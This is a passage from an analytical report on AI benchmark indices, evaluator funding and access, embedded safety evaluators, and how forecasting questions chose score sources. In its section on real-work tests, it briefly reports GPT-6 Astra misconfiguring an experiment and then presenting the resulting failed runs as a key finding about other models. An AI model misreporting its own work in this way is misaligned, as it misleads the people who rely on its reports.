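| Model A | 70% | 40% | 55.0% | 145.0 |
| Model B | 45% | 60% | 52.5% | 146.7 |

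Model A has the higher simple average, 55% to 52.5%. The last column gives each model's estimated ability, the value that minimizes the sum of squared differences between its expected and actual scores. Model A's estimated ability is 145.0, which gives expected scores of 49% and 48%. Model B's is higher, at 146.7, which gives expected scores of 53% and 57%.

The order changes because test 2 has more influence on the estimate. Near the midpoint, one extra point of ability raises the expected score by about five percentage points on test 2, but by only about two on test 1. A small change in the estimated ability can therefore bring the expected score on test 2 close to the actual one while hardly affecting the fit on test 1.

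A weighted average could also put model B first, but only if test 2 had more than 56% of the weight. Artificial Analysis would have to choose such a weight, while Epoch AI's method derives each test's influence from the data. Unlike the example, the real calculation also estimates the difficulties and slopes and allows some benchmarks to have noisier results than others.

### Developer-reported scores in Epoch AI's index

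Epoch AI's index combines 13 benchmarks that Epoch AI runs itself, 32 with results from outside leaderboards, and 14 with results reported by the models' developers. The developer-reported benchmarks make up 24% of the total, but they have much less influence than that on the scores of new models.

Most of the 14 are older tests, such as MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, which were useful for comparing models in 2023. A leading model today would get nearly everything right on them. At an expected score of 98%, an extra point of ability raises the score only about a thirteenth as much as it does at 50%, so the score is almost useless for measuring the model's ability. These tests matter more for older models and affect newer ones only indirectly, through the estimates of benchmarks that connect the two groups. Cybench, a cybersecurity test, is more recent than most of the others.

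Even an inflated score on a useful test would have a limited effect on a model's index score. Suppose a model has ten equally informative scores near 50%, each on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. If the developer overstates one score by five percentage points, the model's ability on that test appears two points too high, and its index score rises by only about 0.2.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only the results that make their models look good. To limit this bias, it relies on its own tests and independent leaderboards, where results appear whether or not they are flattering. The outside leaderboards aren't entirely independent of developers, though, since they include GDPval, which OpenAI created to test models on workplace tasks.

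### The ranking of GPT-6 Astra

Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra differently in September 2026. *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* (서, 2026), published by the Korean outlet iNews24, reported that Artificial Analysis first gave Astra 61 points, tying it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for fifth among 202 models. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reported that Astra set a record of 166 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. Epoch AI's *AI in math* page dates this result to 16 September. The two indices use unrelated scales, so only the ranks can be compared.

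In its original assessment, reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis said that Astra used fewer tokens than Sol "for similar performance". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called Astra a generational leap. 서 quoted a Reddit user who questioned how far to trust a benchmark that scored the two models equally. 서 also cited The Decoder's view that existing benchmarks had missed Astra's progress.

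The dispute had practical consequences in South Korea, where the government had used the index in a programme to select domestic AI models. Motif Technologies had the highest index score of the participants, 47, but was eliminated in the overall evaluation. This outcome had already led to a debate about whether developers were training models to do well on benchmarks instead of making them better in general.

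Artificial Analysis changed its index twice within days of Astra's launch. Version 4.2, released on 4 September, dropped GPQA Diamond because leading models had nearly reached the maximum score, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents. Astra was now four points ahead of Sol but still behind Fable 5.1. Version 4.3 then replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, and a customer-service test with AutomationBench-AA, which covers routine office work across several apps. On this version, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first.

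| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

The harder tests lowered every model's score, but Astra's fell least. Most of its new six-point lead over Sol can be traced to individual tests by multiplying each difference by the test's weight:

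| Part of version 4.3 | Astra compared with Sol | Weight | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding hallucinations | +41 points | 5% | +2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | +19 points | 10% | +1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | +90 Elo | 15% | +0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | +8.5 points | 5% | +0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | +4 points | 10% | +0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | +4 points | 10% | +0.4 |
| GDPval-AA (workplace tasks) | −45 Elo | 10% | −0.2 |

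The two Elo rows assume the conversion that Artificial Analysis now uses for AA-Briefcase. The effects add up to 5.7 points. Four of these points come from two components with a combined weight of only 15%, because Astra hallucinates much less than Sol and is much better at terminal tasks. A moderate change in the weights could therefore have made the improvement look much larger or smaller.

Artificial Analysis revised its index after a disputed result, so readers may suspect that it did so because people disliked the result. The company said that it had been planning version 5 for months, had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, and now wanted to keep pace with the newest models. The changes did not all favour OpenAI, since Anthropic's models led AA-Briefcase, the new test with the largest weight. Still, revising an index after a disputed result makes it harder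 to tell whether a model has improved or the index has changed in its favour.

Version 4.3 left only a small disagreement between the indices, with a tie on one and a two-point lead for Astra on the other. Differences in the subjects they cover probably explain much of it. In Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software, Astra had 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software, three points below Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's data includes several mathematics benchmarks, while version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index had no test devoted to mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern in earlier Anthropic models, so the share of mathematics in an index can decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic comes first.

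### Tests of real work

Epoch AI's own measures can also give conflicting results. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of its index. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on hand-graded tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

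The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) include graphic design and planning research projects. Graders check the model's work against a list of requirements they would also apply to an employee's work, and the score is the share of requirements the model meets. Epoch AI would consider it fine to automate a task if the model scored 100%. Hong, Burnham and Bye explain that a score of 65% still means a failed task, because someone would have to find and correct the mistakes.

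A benchmark with short answers would probably not have captured one of the errors in their October round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, still produced a chart with too much information to be clear.

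In that round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65% a month later, although it scored much higher on the benchmark index than GPT-6 Astra had in September. If the tasks and grading stayed comparable, OpenAI's benchmark gains brought no overall improvement on this kind of work, whereas Anthropic's newer model improved considerably.

The 17-point gap on real work is less precise than it may look. The October round averaged only five task categories, and grading design or research plans requires judgment. Still, one bad result is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the November average also weighted five categories equally, the differences between the two models in those categories would have to total 85 points.

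The set of tasks also changes as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult but lowers the average score, so scores can stay the same even as models improve.

Another test of professional work gave the opposite ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, though they considered it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, whereas Epoch AI's test covers the work of one research organisation. The two results are compatible because a model can be better at the specialist tasks in GDPx and worse at Epoch AI's work.

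### Corrections and new versions

Some disagreements come from mistakes, which evaluators correct in later versions. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis fixed two problems that could make models lose points for correct work. It fixed errors and ambiguities in the answer key of a test on long documents, and it stopped counting slow but correct code as a failure on SciCode, a scientific programming test.

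Replacing a grading model can also change scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis switched to GPT-5.6 Luna for grading three tests that three other models had graded. It chose Luna because its grades agreed closely with those of human graders. Artificial Analysis also updated a fourth test. Most models' scores on its index changed by less than one point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index.

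Claude Fable 5's score has changed considerably across versions. The Batch reported a score of 64.9, presumably from the version before 4.1. Artificial Analysis gave the model 60 under version 4.1 in June, and it later scored 62.1 under version 4.1.1 and 50 under version 4.3. Anyone who compared the first and last scores without checking the versions would conclude that the model had become much worse.

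Smaller changes can occur even when the test keeps its name. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis reported that Astra met every requirement on 33.2% of attempts at GDP.pdf tasks. Five days later, it reported 31%. The test has only 100 tasks, so a new set of runs could easily produce this difference, but Artificial Analysis did not explain it in the second announcement.

Artificial Analysis freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model joins the index, so that later comparisons do not change the model's index total. The rating on the AA-Briefcase page can still change. As Raschka notes, someone who recalculates the index from its published components may therefore get a slightly different total.

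Epoch AI's index also changes because each new result goes into a joint calculation, which can slightly move a model's score even if nobody has tested the model again. Epoch AI announced a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on 11 November, but its GPT-5.2 page now lists the best score of any model as 173.

The data and the method have changed too. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an index of 41 benchmarks, but the current list has 59. Epoch AI now calculates the general index with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each ability. It still uses the older method, described on its *Domain-specific ECI* page, to calculate the separate scores for subjects such as mathematics.

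Epoch AI also adjusts for known errors in the benchmarks. It estimates that 40% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath Tier 4 were faulty, so it divides scores on that version by 0.6. This raises GPT-5.5's old score from 35.4% to 59%, but the model scored 72.5% when Epoch AI tested it on the corrected problems. Epoch AI uses only the newer score when it has both, so any inaccuracy in the adjustment affects only models it has not retested.

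## Who pays independent evaluators and what access they get

A score is called independent if someone other than the developer ran the test. The developer may still have paid the evaluator, given it access to the model before release, seen the questions, or required its permission before the results were published. These terms vary between evaluators and between projects by the same evaluator.

### Who pays

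Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has given about $48 million since June 2022, or 96% of the listed total. None of the listed donors is an AI developer.

Developers pay for particular projects. Epoch AI's list of "collaborations and consultations" includes model evaluations with xAI and Google DeepMind, the FrontierMath test of Google's AI co-mathematician, and an audit of FrontierMath's data with OpenAI. The list gives no amounts and may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

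The best-documented case is the Grok 4 run of July 2025. Epoch AI disclosed that xAI paid for the evaluation and provided compute credits. The two organisations signed no confidentiality agreement, and Epoch AI kept full editorial control. xAI recommended a limit of 128,000 tokens per reply, which was not an obvious advantage because Epoch AI normally sets no limit. The published Tier 4 score was only 2%.

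Companies that sell access to models can be sponsors too. OpenRouter supplied credits for Epoch AI's comparison of hosting companies. Epoch AI still reported that requests through OpenRouter ran into rate limits and that the reasoning-effort setting in those requests never reached one host.

ARC Prize takes donations directly from developers. In November 2025, it announced that five AI companies were funding the development of ARC-AGI-3. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, lists contributions of $1 million from xAI and $2 million from Ndea, an AI company started by ARC Prize's founders. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize discloses all donors and gives them no say over what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about that company's models.

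Artificial Analysis is a business with investors. Its co-founder Micah Hill-Smith said in an interview for Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026) that nobody pays to appear on its public website. The company earns its money from subscriptions and private benchmarking, and its benchmarking customers include AI developers, whose models it also ranks. A company brochure (Artificial Analysis, 2025) offered subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter and "AI Launch Support", which included "independent validation".

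Artificial Analysis names its backers but does not publish what share of its revenue comes from developers. The backers include Adam D'Angelo, who has served on OpenAI's board, and Shawn Wang, who conducted the Latent Space interview. LMArena also has commercial ties to developers. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that it evaluates models for OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft.

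### Early access and private endpoints

Early access lets an evaluator publish when a model launches, instead of weeks later. OpenAI gave Epoch AI access to GPT-5.4 before its release. Epoch AI's post reported a record on FrontierMath, along with less flattering results. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the unsolved problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems. It solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, but apparently by using a shortcut from a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about. Epoch AI did not state the terms of its early access in the post, though it has published its terms with xAI.

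A short period of early access can lower a model's benchmark score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR expected that more effort to elicit the model's abilities would produce better benchmark results.

With private access, a developer could also connect the evaluator to a stronger model than the one it sells. Artificial Analysis tries to prevent this by opening accounts that developers cannot trace to it and repeating its tests through them, which it calls a mystery shopper policy. Hill-Smith said that no developer had objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors can't manipulate the results.

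Anonymous tests can detect only fairly large differences. Artificial Analysis aims for a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus one point on its index. If the errors in the two runs are independent, the difference between their scores has an interval of about plus or minus 1.4 points, so a smaller boost from a private endpoint would probably go unnoticed. Evaluators also can't run the check until the model is on sale, and by then the press may already have reported the first score.

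### Permission to publish

The terms for pre-release safety tests are stricter than those xAI gave Epoch AI. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. One extract requires OpenAI's written approval before any publication and treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Another exempts noncommercial research on versions that OpenAI has made generally available, so an assessor could publish such research freely, but only after launch.

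OpenAI says it reviews its assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all of its assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good score, but an assessor that wants another contract still has a reason to keep the company satisfied.

When ARC Prize tests a model before its public release, it publishes the results no later than 30 days after the release, and sponsors cannot impose a longer delay. If it omits results for a reasoning effort setting, it promises to say so and explain why.

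### Who holds the questions

OpenAI's ownership of most FrontierMath problems is unusual, but any test run through a developer's API reveals the questions to that developer. ARC Prize calls its main test set "semi-private" for this reason. It requires each provider to agree not to retain the data and plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

Special data-retention agreements are hard to combine with anonymous testing. An evaluator normally has to identify itself to get one, and the developer could then treat the evaluator's account differently. An evaluator with a private test may have to choose between protecting its questions and checking the endpoint anonymously.

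ARC Prize also looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks, and treats a narrowing gap as a warning. This makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier and a leak would raise the lower, semi-private score. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expects the semi-private score to be higher, so a leak would widen the gap. The comparison is of little use on either benchmark once models score close to 100% on both sets.

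ARC Prize also uses this comparison to help decide whether to verify results from its community leaderboard. It selects a few exceptional open-source entries, reviews their code and runs them on the semi-private tasks. It accepts a new score if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. An entry that scores 60% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games could pass with a semi-private score of 45% to 75%. The wide margin does not make the verified score less accurate, because that score is the semi-private one.

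A panel of three academics reviews ARC Prize's policy and methods but not each individual result.

### Whether money has changed a score

Developers benefit from high scores and know best how to run their own models. Evaluators benefit from publishing quickly and from keeping the access and credits that developers provide. Working quickly tends to lower scores because it leaves less time to repeat failed requests or find good settings. Scores could also be pushed up if evaluators who depend on a developer are reluctant to publish a poor result.

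The cases described here give no evidence that payment raised a score. Epoch AI published low scores for Grok 4 even though xAI had paid for the run, and low scores for o3 even though OpenAI had funded the benchmark. It probably wouldn't have published either set if its funders had been putting heavy pressure on it.

Subtler favours, such as repeating a run that went badly, would be harder to detect. One check is to compare Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond scores with those of another evaluator, Vals AI, for the three models both tested.

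| Model | Developer on Epoch AI's list of collaborations | Epoch AI | Vals AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Yes | 87.0% | 88.1% | −1.1 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 84.5% | 85.6% | −1.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 67.0% | 69.4% | −2.4 |

Epoch AI's scores are lower than Vals AI's for all three models. The gap is 1.3 points smaller for the two developers that have worked with Epoch AI. Favouritism would have this effect, but chance could easily explain a difference this small. A comparison of three models could reveal only a large bias, and there is no sign of one.

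Money more plausibly affects which models an evaluator tests. ARC Prize went over its $10,000 limit in all twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra, which cost about $357,000 in total. The runs produced the best available comparison of two harnesses, but ARC Prize selects models at its own discretion and might not have made the same exception for a less prominent developer. Costs of this size also make credits hard to refuse. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing, which would not pay for two such sets of runs.

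### An outside auditor for launch scores

Some evaluation researchers want outside auditors, rather than developers, to produce the benchmark scores published at a model's launch. Under one proposal, a developer would give an auditor access to a new model at least a week before release. The auditor would run each benchmark with a standard harness and, if the developer wished, with the developer's own setup too, and would publish all the scores on launch day.

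ARC Prize came close to this arrangement when it tested Astra and published scores for both harnesses. Many reports still compared 99.9% with 7.8%, so the auditor would also need to require developers to label the number they advertise.

Auditing with both setups would help most on agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, where it could separate the effect of the harness from other causes. A second setup would add little on GPQA Diamond because the typical gap is small.

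Several problems would remain:

- If developers choose the benchmarks, they can leave out those on which their models do badly. DeepSeek's report on V4 Pro, for example, lacked two tests on which CAISI found the model well behind. The auditor should therefore choose some of the tests.
- A week is short for long agent tasks, especially if the API is unreliable. The auditor would need the right to publish a provisional score and correct it later.
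- The developer might release a different version from the one it submitted. Repeating a few tests through an anonymous account after launch could reveal a large change.
- A rule about launches would not cover scores that a developer announces months before the release, as OpenAI did with o3.

The auditor would also need funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. This would make the auditor less dependent on any one developer, but it would still depend on the industry as a whole unless outsiders decided who received the money.

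### The embedded evaluators of 2026

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Because the agreements concern safety, they do not provide audited launch scores, but they show what access and publication rights a developer may accept.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

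METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

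OpenAI chose four evaluators for the first phase of its embedded assessments: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR described the programme as much more restrictive (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the access fell short of Altman's pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

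The published terms support that criticism. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

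Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable.

Some of these terms would suit launch scores well. A benchmark result reveals little that a company needs to hide, but the harness and computing budget behind it may be confidential, as they were for o3. An auditor could agree to withhold those details if it could say that it had withheld them, so that readers would know outsiders could not repeat the run.

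Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It is unclear whether all benchmark organisations would meet this standard. Epoch AI holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, but does not name the companies. If the portfolio included Google's parent company, Epoch AI would not meet the standard when it evaluated Gemini. Artificial Analysis and LMArena would have to show that they could afford to lose any one developer as a customer.

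## How forecasting questions have named their score source

The writer of a forecasting question decides in the resolution rules whether a developer's score or an independent one will count, or leaves that decision to whoever resolves the question. Most rules use one of four kinds of source clause, and some name no source.

### Four kinds of source clause

The narrowest wording names the benchmark maintainer's own results as the source. Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, asked whether the AI leading FrontierMath at the end of 2025 would also have been "#1 in Elo according to Chatbot Arena Leaderboard". Only LMArena publishes that leaderboard, so traders had no competing source to cite. The Epoch Capabilities Index also has a single source, Epoch AI. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, predicted that the top score on the index would be 169 at the end of 2026.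 Revisions can still affect such a forecast, since Epoch AI recalculates old scores whenever new results come in.

A broader clause accepts the highest score reported by anyone. Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* was to resolve to the "highest publicly reported score", including scores from developers, provided that "a rough consensus of AI experts" accepted it. The rules did not specify who the experts were or how to determine their views. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* accepts any credible report, including a blog post, so a company's launch announcement could settle it. The market's creator decides whether a result is valid.

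Other questions name an arbiter, who decides which published score qualifies but does not run the test. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, was the arbiter for its 2025 forecasting survey and for the copies of its questions on Manifold. On many Manifold markets, the arbiter is the market's creator. The creator of one market on AI in 2026 promised to settle any ambiguity "to my best judgement".

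The fourth kind combines a primary source with a fallback. The rules of Accrue's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025?* named Epoch AI as the primary source but added that "a consensus of credible reporting may also be used". Many markets on Polymarket, where people bet real money, use much the same formula. The word "may" leaves open when the fallback applies. If Epoch AI had measured 88% and a dozen news sites had repeated a company's claim of 91%, a trader could have argued for either result. The dozen reports would have looked like a consensus even though they all came from one run.

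The Manifold market *Will an AI score over 30% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025* did not name a source for the score. Its description was a passage from Epoch AI's launch announcement, which might suggest that Epoch AI's figures would count. The market resolved yes on 20 February, based on OpenAI's figure for o3-mini.

The clause naming the score source matters only if the candidate sources report scores on different sides of the threshold. On Metaculus, a platform where people submit probabilities instead of trading, 293 forecasters answered *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* The question resolved no. AI Digest's figure for the best score of 2025 was 40.7%, so even a twenty-point dispute over the score would not have changed the outcome.

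### The rules of the 2025 FrontierMath question

AI Digest's survey asked for the best performance on FrontierMath by 31 December 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 during that period, so some people answered before they knew its score and others answered afterwards.

Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* reproduces the rules. They allowed any tools, harness or method of elicitation under two main conditions:

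- The system could not have a systematic unfair advantage over people. This ruled out pass@k, because mathematicians have to commit to one answer and cannot submit several for automatic grading.
- The system could not use more computing than the wages of a person who did the same task equally well would buy.

If there was evidence that a model had trained on the problems and gained substantially from it, the arbiter would adjust or disqualify the score.

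These rules favoured neither developers nor independent evaluators. A developer's score from a private harness could count, but only if somebody knew how the developer had obtained it and what it had cost. Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project who helped write the survey and decided how its questions resolved, said majority voting was acceptable within the cost limit, since people can also try several approaches before they answer.

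The ban on pass@k also affected SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had announced 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score because they understood it to be the best of five attempts. A human programmer fixing a real bug does not normally have hidden tests to show which of five repairs is best.

### Estimating o3's score from its cost

After the o3 announcement, Manifold user Eric Neyman asked Lifland how the FrontierMath question would resolve if the year ended immediately. OpenAI had reported over 25% but had not said how much compute it used. Neyman guessed 5–10%, based on the lower of the two scores in OpenAI's chart.

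Lifland replied that he would first ask Epoch AI or OpenAI for more information. If they could not help, he would look for the highest score at which o3 cost no more than a human. He took o3's two scores as 8% and 25%, and estimated what each would cost per problem for the model and for a human.

He guessed that a graduate student would need about four hours, or $200, for a problem at the 8th percentile of difficulty, and about three days, or $1,000, for one at the 25th percentile. For o3, he relied on a social media post in which an Epoch AI employee suggested that OpenAI had spent roughly as much on FrontierMath as on ARC-AGI. The ARC-AGI runs had cost about $2,000 in total at the low setting and $350,000 at the high one.

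Lifland first read the post as comparing costs per problem and put o3's cost at $20 per problem for a score of 8% and $10,000 for 25%. He then decided that the employee had probably meant total cost, and lowered the figures to $7 and $1,200, which are about $2,000 and $350,000 divided by 300 problems.

If the logarithm of cost rises in a straight line with the score, the human and AI lines cross at

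score = 8 + 17 × ln(H₈/A₈) / [ln(H₈/A₈) + ln(A₂₅/H₂₅)]

where H and A are the human and AI costs per problem at the score in the subscript, and 17 is the distance from 8% to 25%. With the revised costs, ln(200/7) is 3.35 and ln(1,200/1,000) is 0.18. The score is 8 + 17 × 3.35/3.53, or 24.1%, at a cost of about $920 per problem.

| Estimate of o3's cost | At 8% | At 25% | Score where the lines cross |
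|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland's first estimate | $20 | $10,000 | 16.5% |
| Lifland's revised estimate | $7 | $1,200 | 24.1% |
| Same totals divided among 180 problems | $11 | $1,944 | 21.8% |

The last row varies Lifland's method. OpenAI had tested o3 on only 180 problems, so the same total spending would have meant more per problem, and the result falls by about two points.

The method applies the rule sensibly, but its inputs are rough. Lifland called his first answer a low-confidence guess, and a reinterpretation of a single post then raised it by almost eight points. If three days of a graduate student's time had cost $1,200 instead of $1,000, the full 25% would have qualified. Neyman's guess, Lifland's first estimate and his revised estimate all described the same announcement, but they fell in three different answer ranges on Manifold (5–10%, 10–20% and 20–30%).

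The 24% figure for o3 was Lifland's estimate of what the model would have scored on a smaller budget; nobody had observed o3 scoring 24%. Binksmith and colleagues listed it with an asterisk and the note "unconfirmed given uncertainty over cost", but elsewhere on the same page they wrote that o3 had scored 24%. Cotra later wrote that OpenAI had claimed 24%, though OpenAI had claimed more than 25%.

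### OpenAI's 32% and Epoch AI's 11%

The next dispute concerned o3-mini, which had scored over 32% in OpenAI's January 2025 test and 11% in Epoch AI's. Manifold used OpenAI's figure to resolve its copy of the survey question to the highest answer range, 30–100%, and then opened a second market with finer ranges.

Two traders there, Bayesian and bens, argued about whether the first market should have resolved. Bayesian defended the decision, noting that the rules named AI Digest as the source, not Epoch AI, and permitted harnesses and extra computing. Bayesian argued that Epoch AI's simple setup measured what o3-mini could do in one line of reasoning, whereas OpenAI might have run many attempts and found a way to combine them without seeing the answers. The 32% would then be the score of an AI system built on o3-mini, and the question was about systems. Bayesian was about 95% sure that the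 result was genuine and free of statistical malpractice.

The other trader, bens, saw no reason to take a company's internal results seriously, because companies benefit from high scores, choose which benchmarks to publish, and could rerun a test until they get a good result. The 32% was also more than double Epoch AI's figure. To bens, a benchmark score was meaningful only when compared with the scores of other models tested in the same way. A student who took the SAT, the American college admission test, with unlimited time and internet access would get a score that nobody could compare with other students'.

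During the argument, Epoch AI published its finding that developers' GPQA Diamond scores were close to its own. This did not persuade bens, who replied that GPQA was the easiest benchmark to check and so the one on which companies were least likely to cheat. The gaps on agent benchmarks are larger, which partly supports this objection.

Bayesian had the better case under the rules as written. The question was about the best performance of any qualifying system, and using a private harness did not disqualify a system. The comparability argument bens made is a good reason to write a different rule, but it does not show that Manifold broke this one.

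Two other objections to the resolution were better. First, neither trader applied the cost limit to the 32% score. If Lifland's line for human costs continued beyond 25%, the limit at 32% would be about $1,900 per problem. OpenAI's run probably stayed within that limit because o3-mini was a small, cheap model, but outsiders could not check. Second, AI Digest had not yet accepted the score. Bayesian acknowledged this and said Manifold might have to reverse the resolution if AI Digest rejected the score.

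AI Digest's May 2025 update listed o3's 24% as the best result at the end of 2024 and did not mention o3-mini's 32%. AI Digest never had to decide which score to use, because other models had scored higher by December, and the survey resolved to 40.7%. Epoch AI, which reviewed the survey's results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, confirms that this number came from its own evaluations.

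Both markets that used OpenAI's 32% were therefore right in the end, but they resolved early. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), published on 17 October, still reported a best single-run score of 29%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released a month later, scored 38% in Epoch AI's test. On Epoch AI's figures, the market that resolved in February would have stayed open until autumn. If its deadline had been the end of June, using Epoch AI's figures instead of OpenAI's would have reversed the outcome.

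A trader on the February market had noticed another discrepancy, between two evaluations of an older model, o1-mini, and asked whether they were consistent. OpenAI's announcement reported a score of 5.8% on the first attempt, while the original FrontierMath paper reported less than 2%. Someone had already asked for the market to be resolved, and its description didn't say what to do if the evaluations were inconsistent.

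### Where the 2025 survey's results came from

The survey's final values came from several kinds of source. In the table below, the median forecasts and results are from Epoch AI's review.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Same as Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI's own test |
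| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6%, first given as 66.3% | Same as Simular's score for its Agent S |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.5 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks |

Of the five benchmarks, only FrontierMath has a result known to come from the benchmark's maintainer. RE-Bench scores are on a scale where 1 matches a strong reference solution and higher scores are possible, so they are not percentages.

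For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI and the benchmark's maintainers both measured Opus 4.5 at about 77%, four points below the score the survey used. The maintainers ran their test in February 2026, too late for a survey that had to resolve at the turn of the year. If the result had been 77%, the median forecast of 88% would have been 11 points too high instead of seven. Either way, the forecast was very optimistic, because it exceeded the 87% of tasks that at least one model tested by Epoch AI had ever solved.

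The OSWorld result changed after Epoch AI published its review. Simular, a company that makes software that operates computers, had announced a score of 72.6% on 16 December, before the deadline (Simular, 2025). Simular's system runs on other companies' models, so the score is not developer-reported under the usual definition. But Simular built the harness and benefits from a high score just as a model developer would.

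A practical weakness of any rule that takes the best score reported by anyone is that the arbiter may miss that score. AI Digest missed one at the start of the survey, when it told forecasters that the best score on Cybench was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

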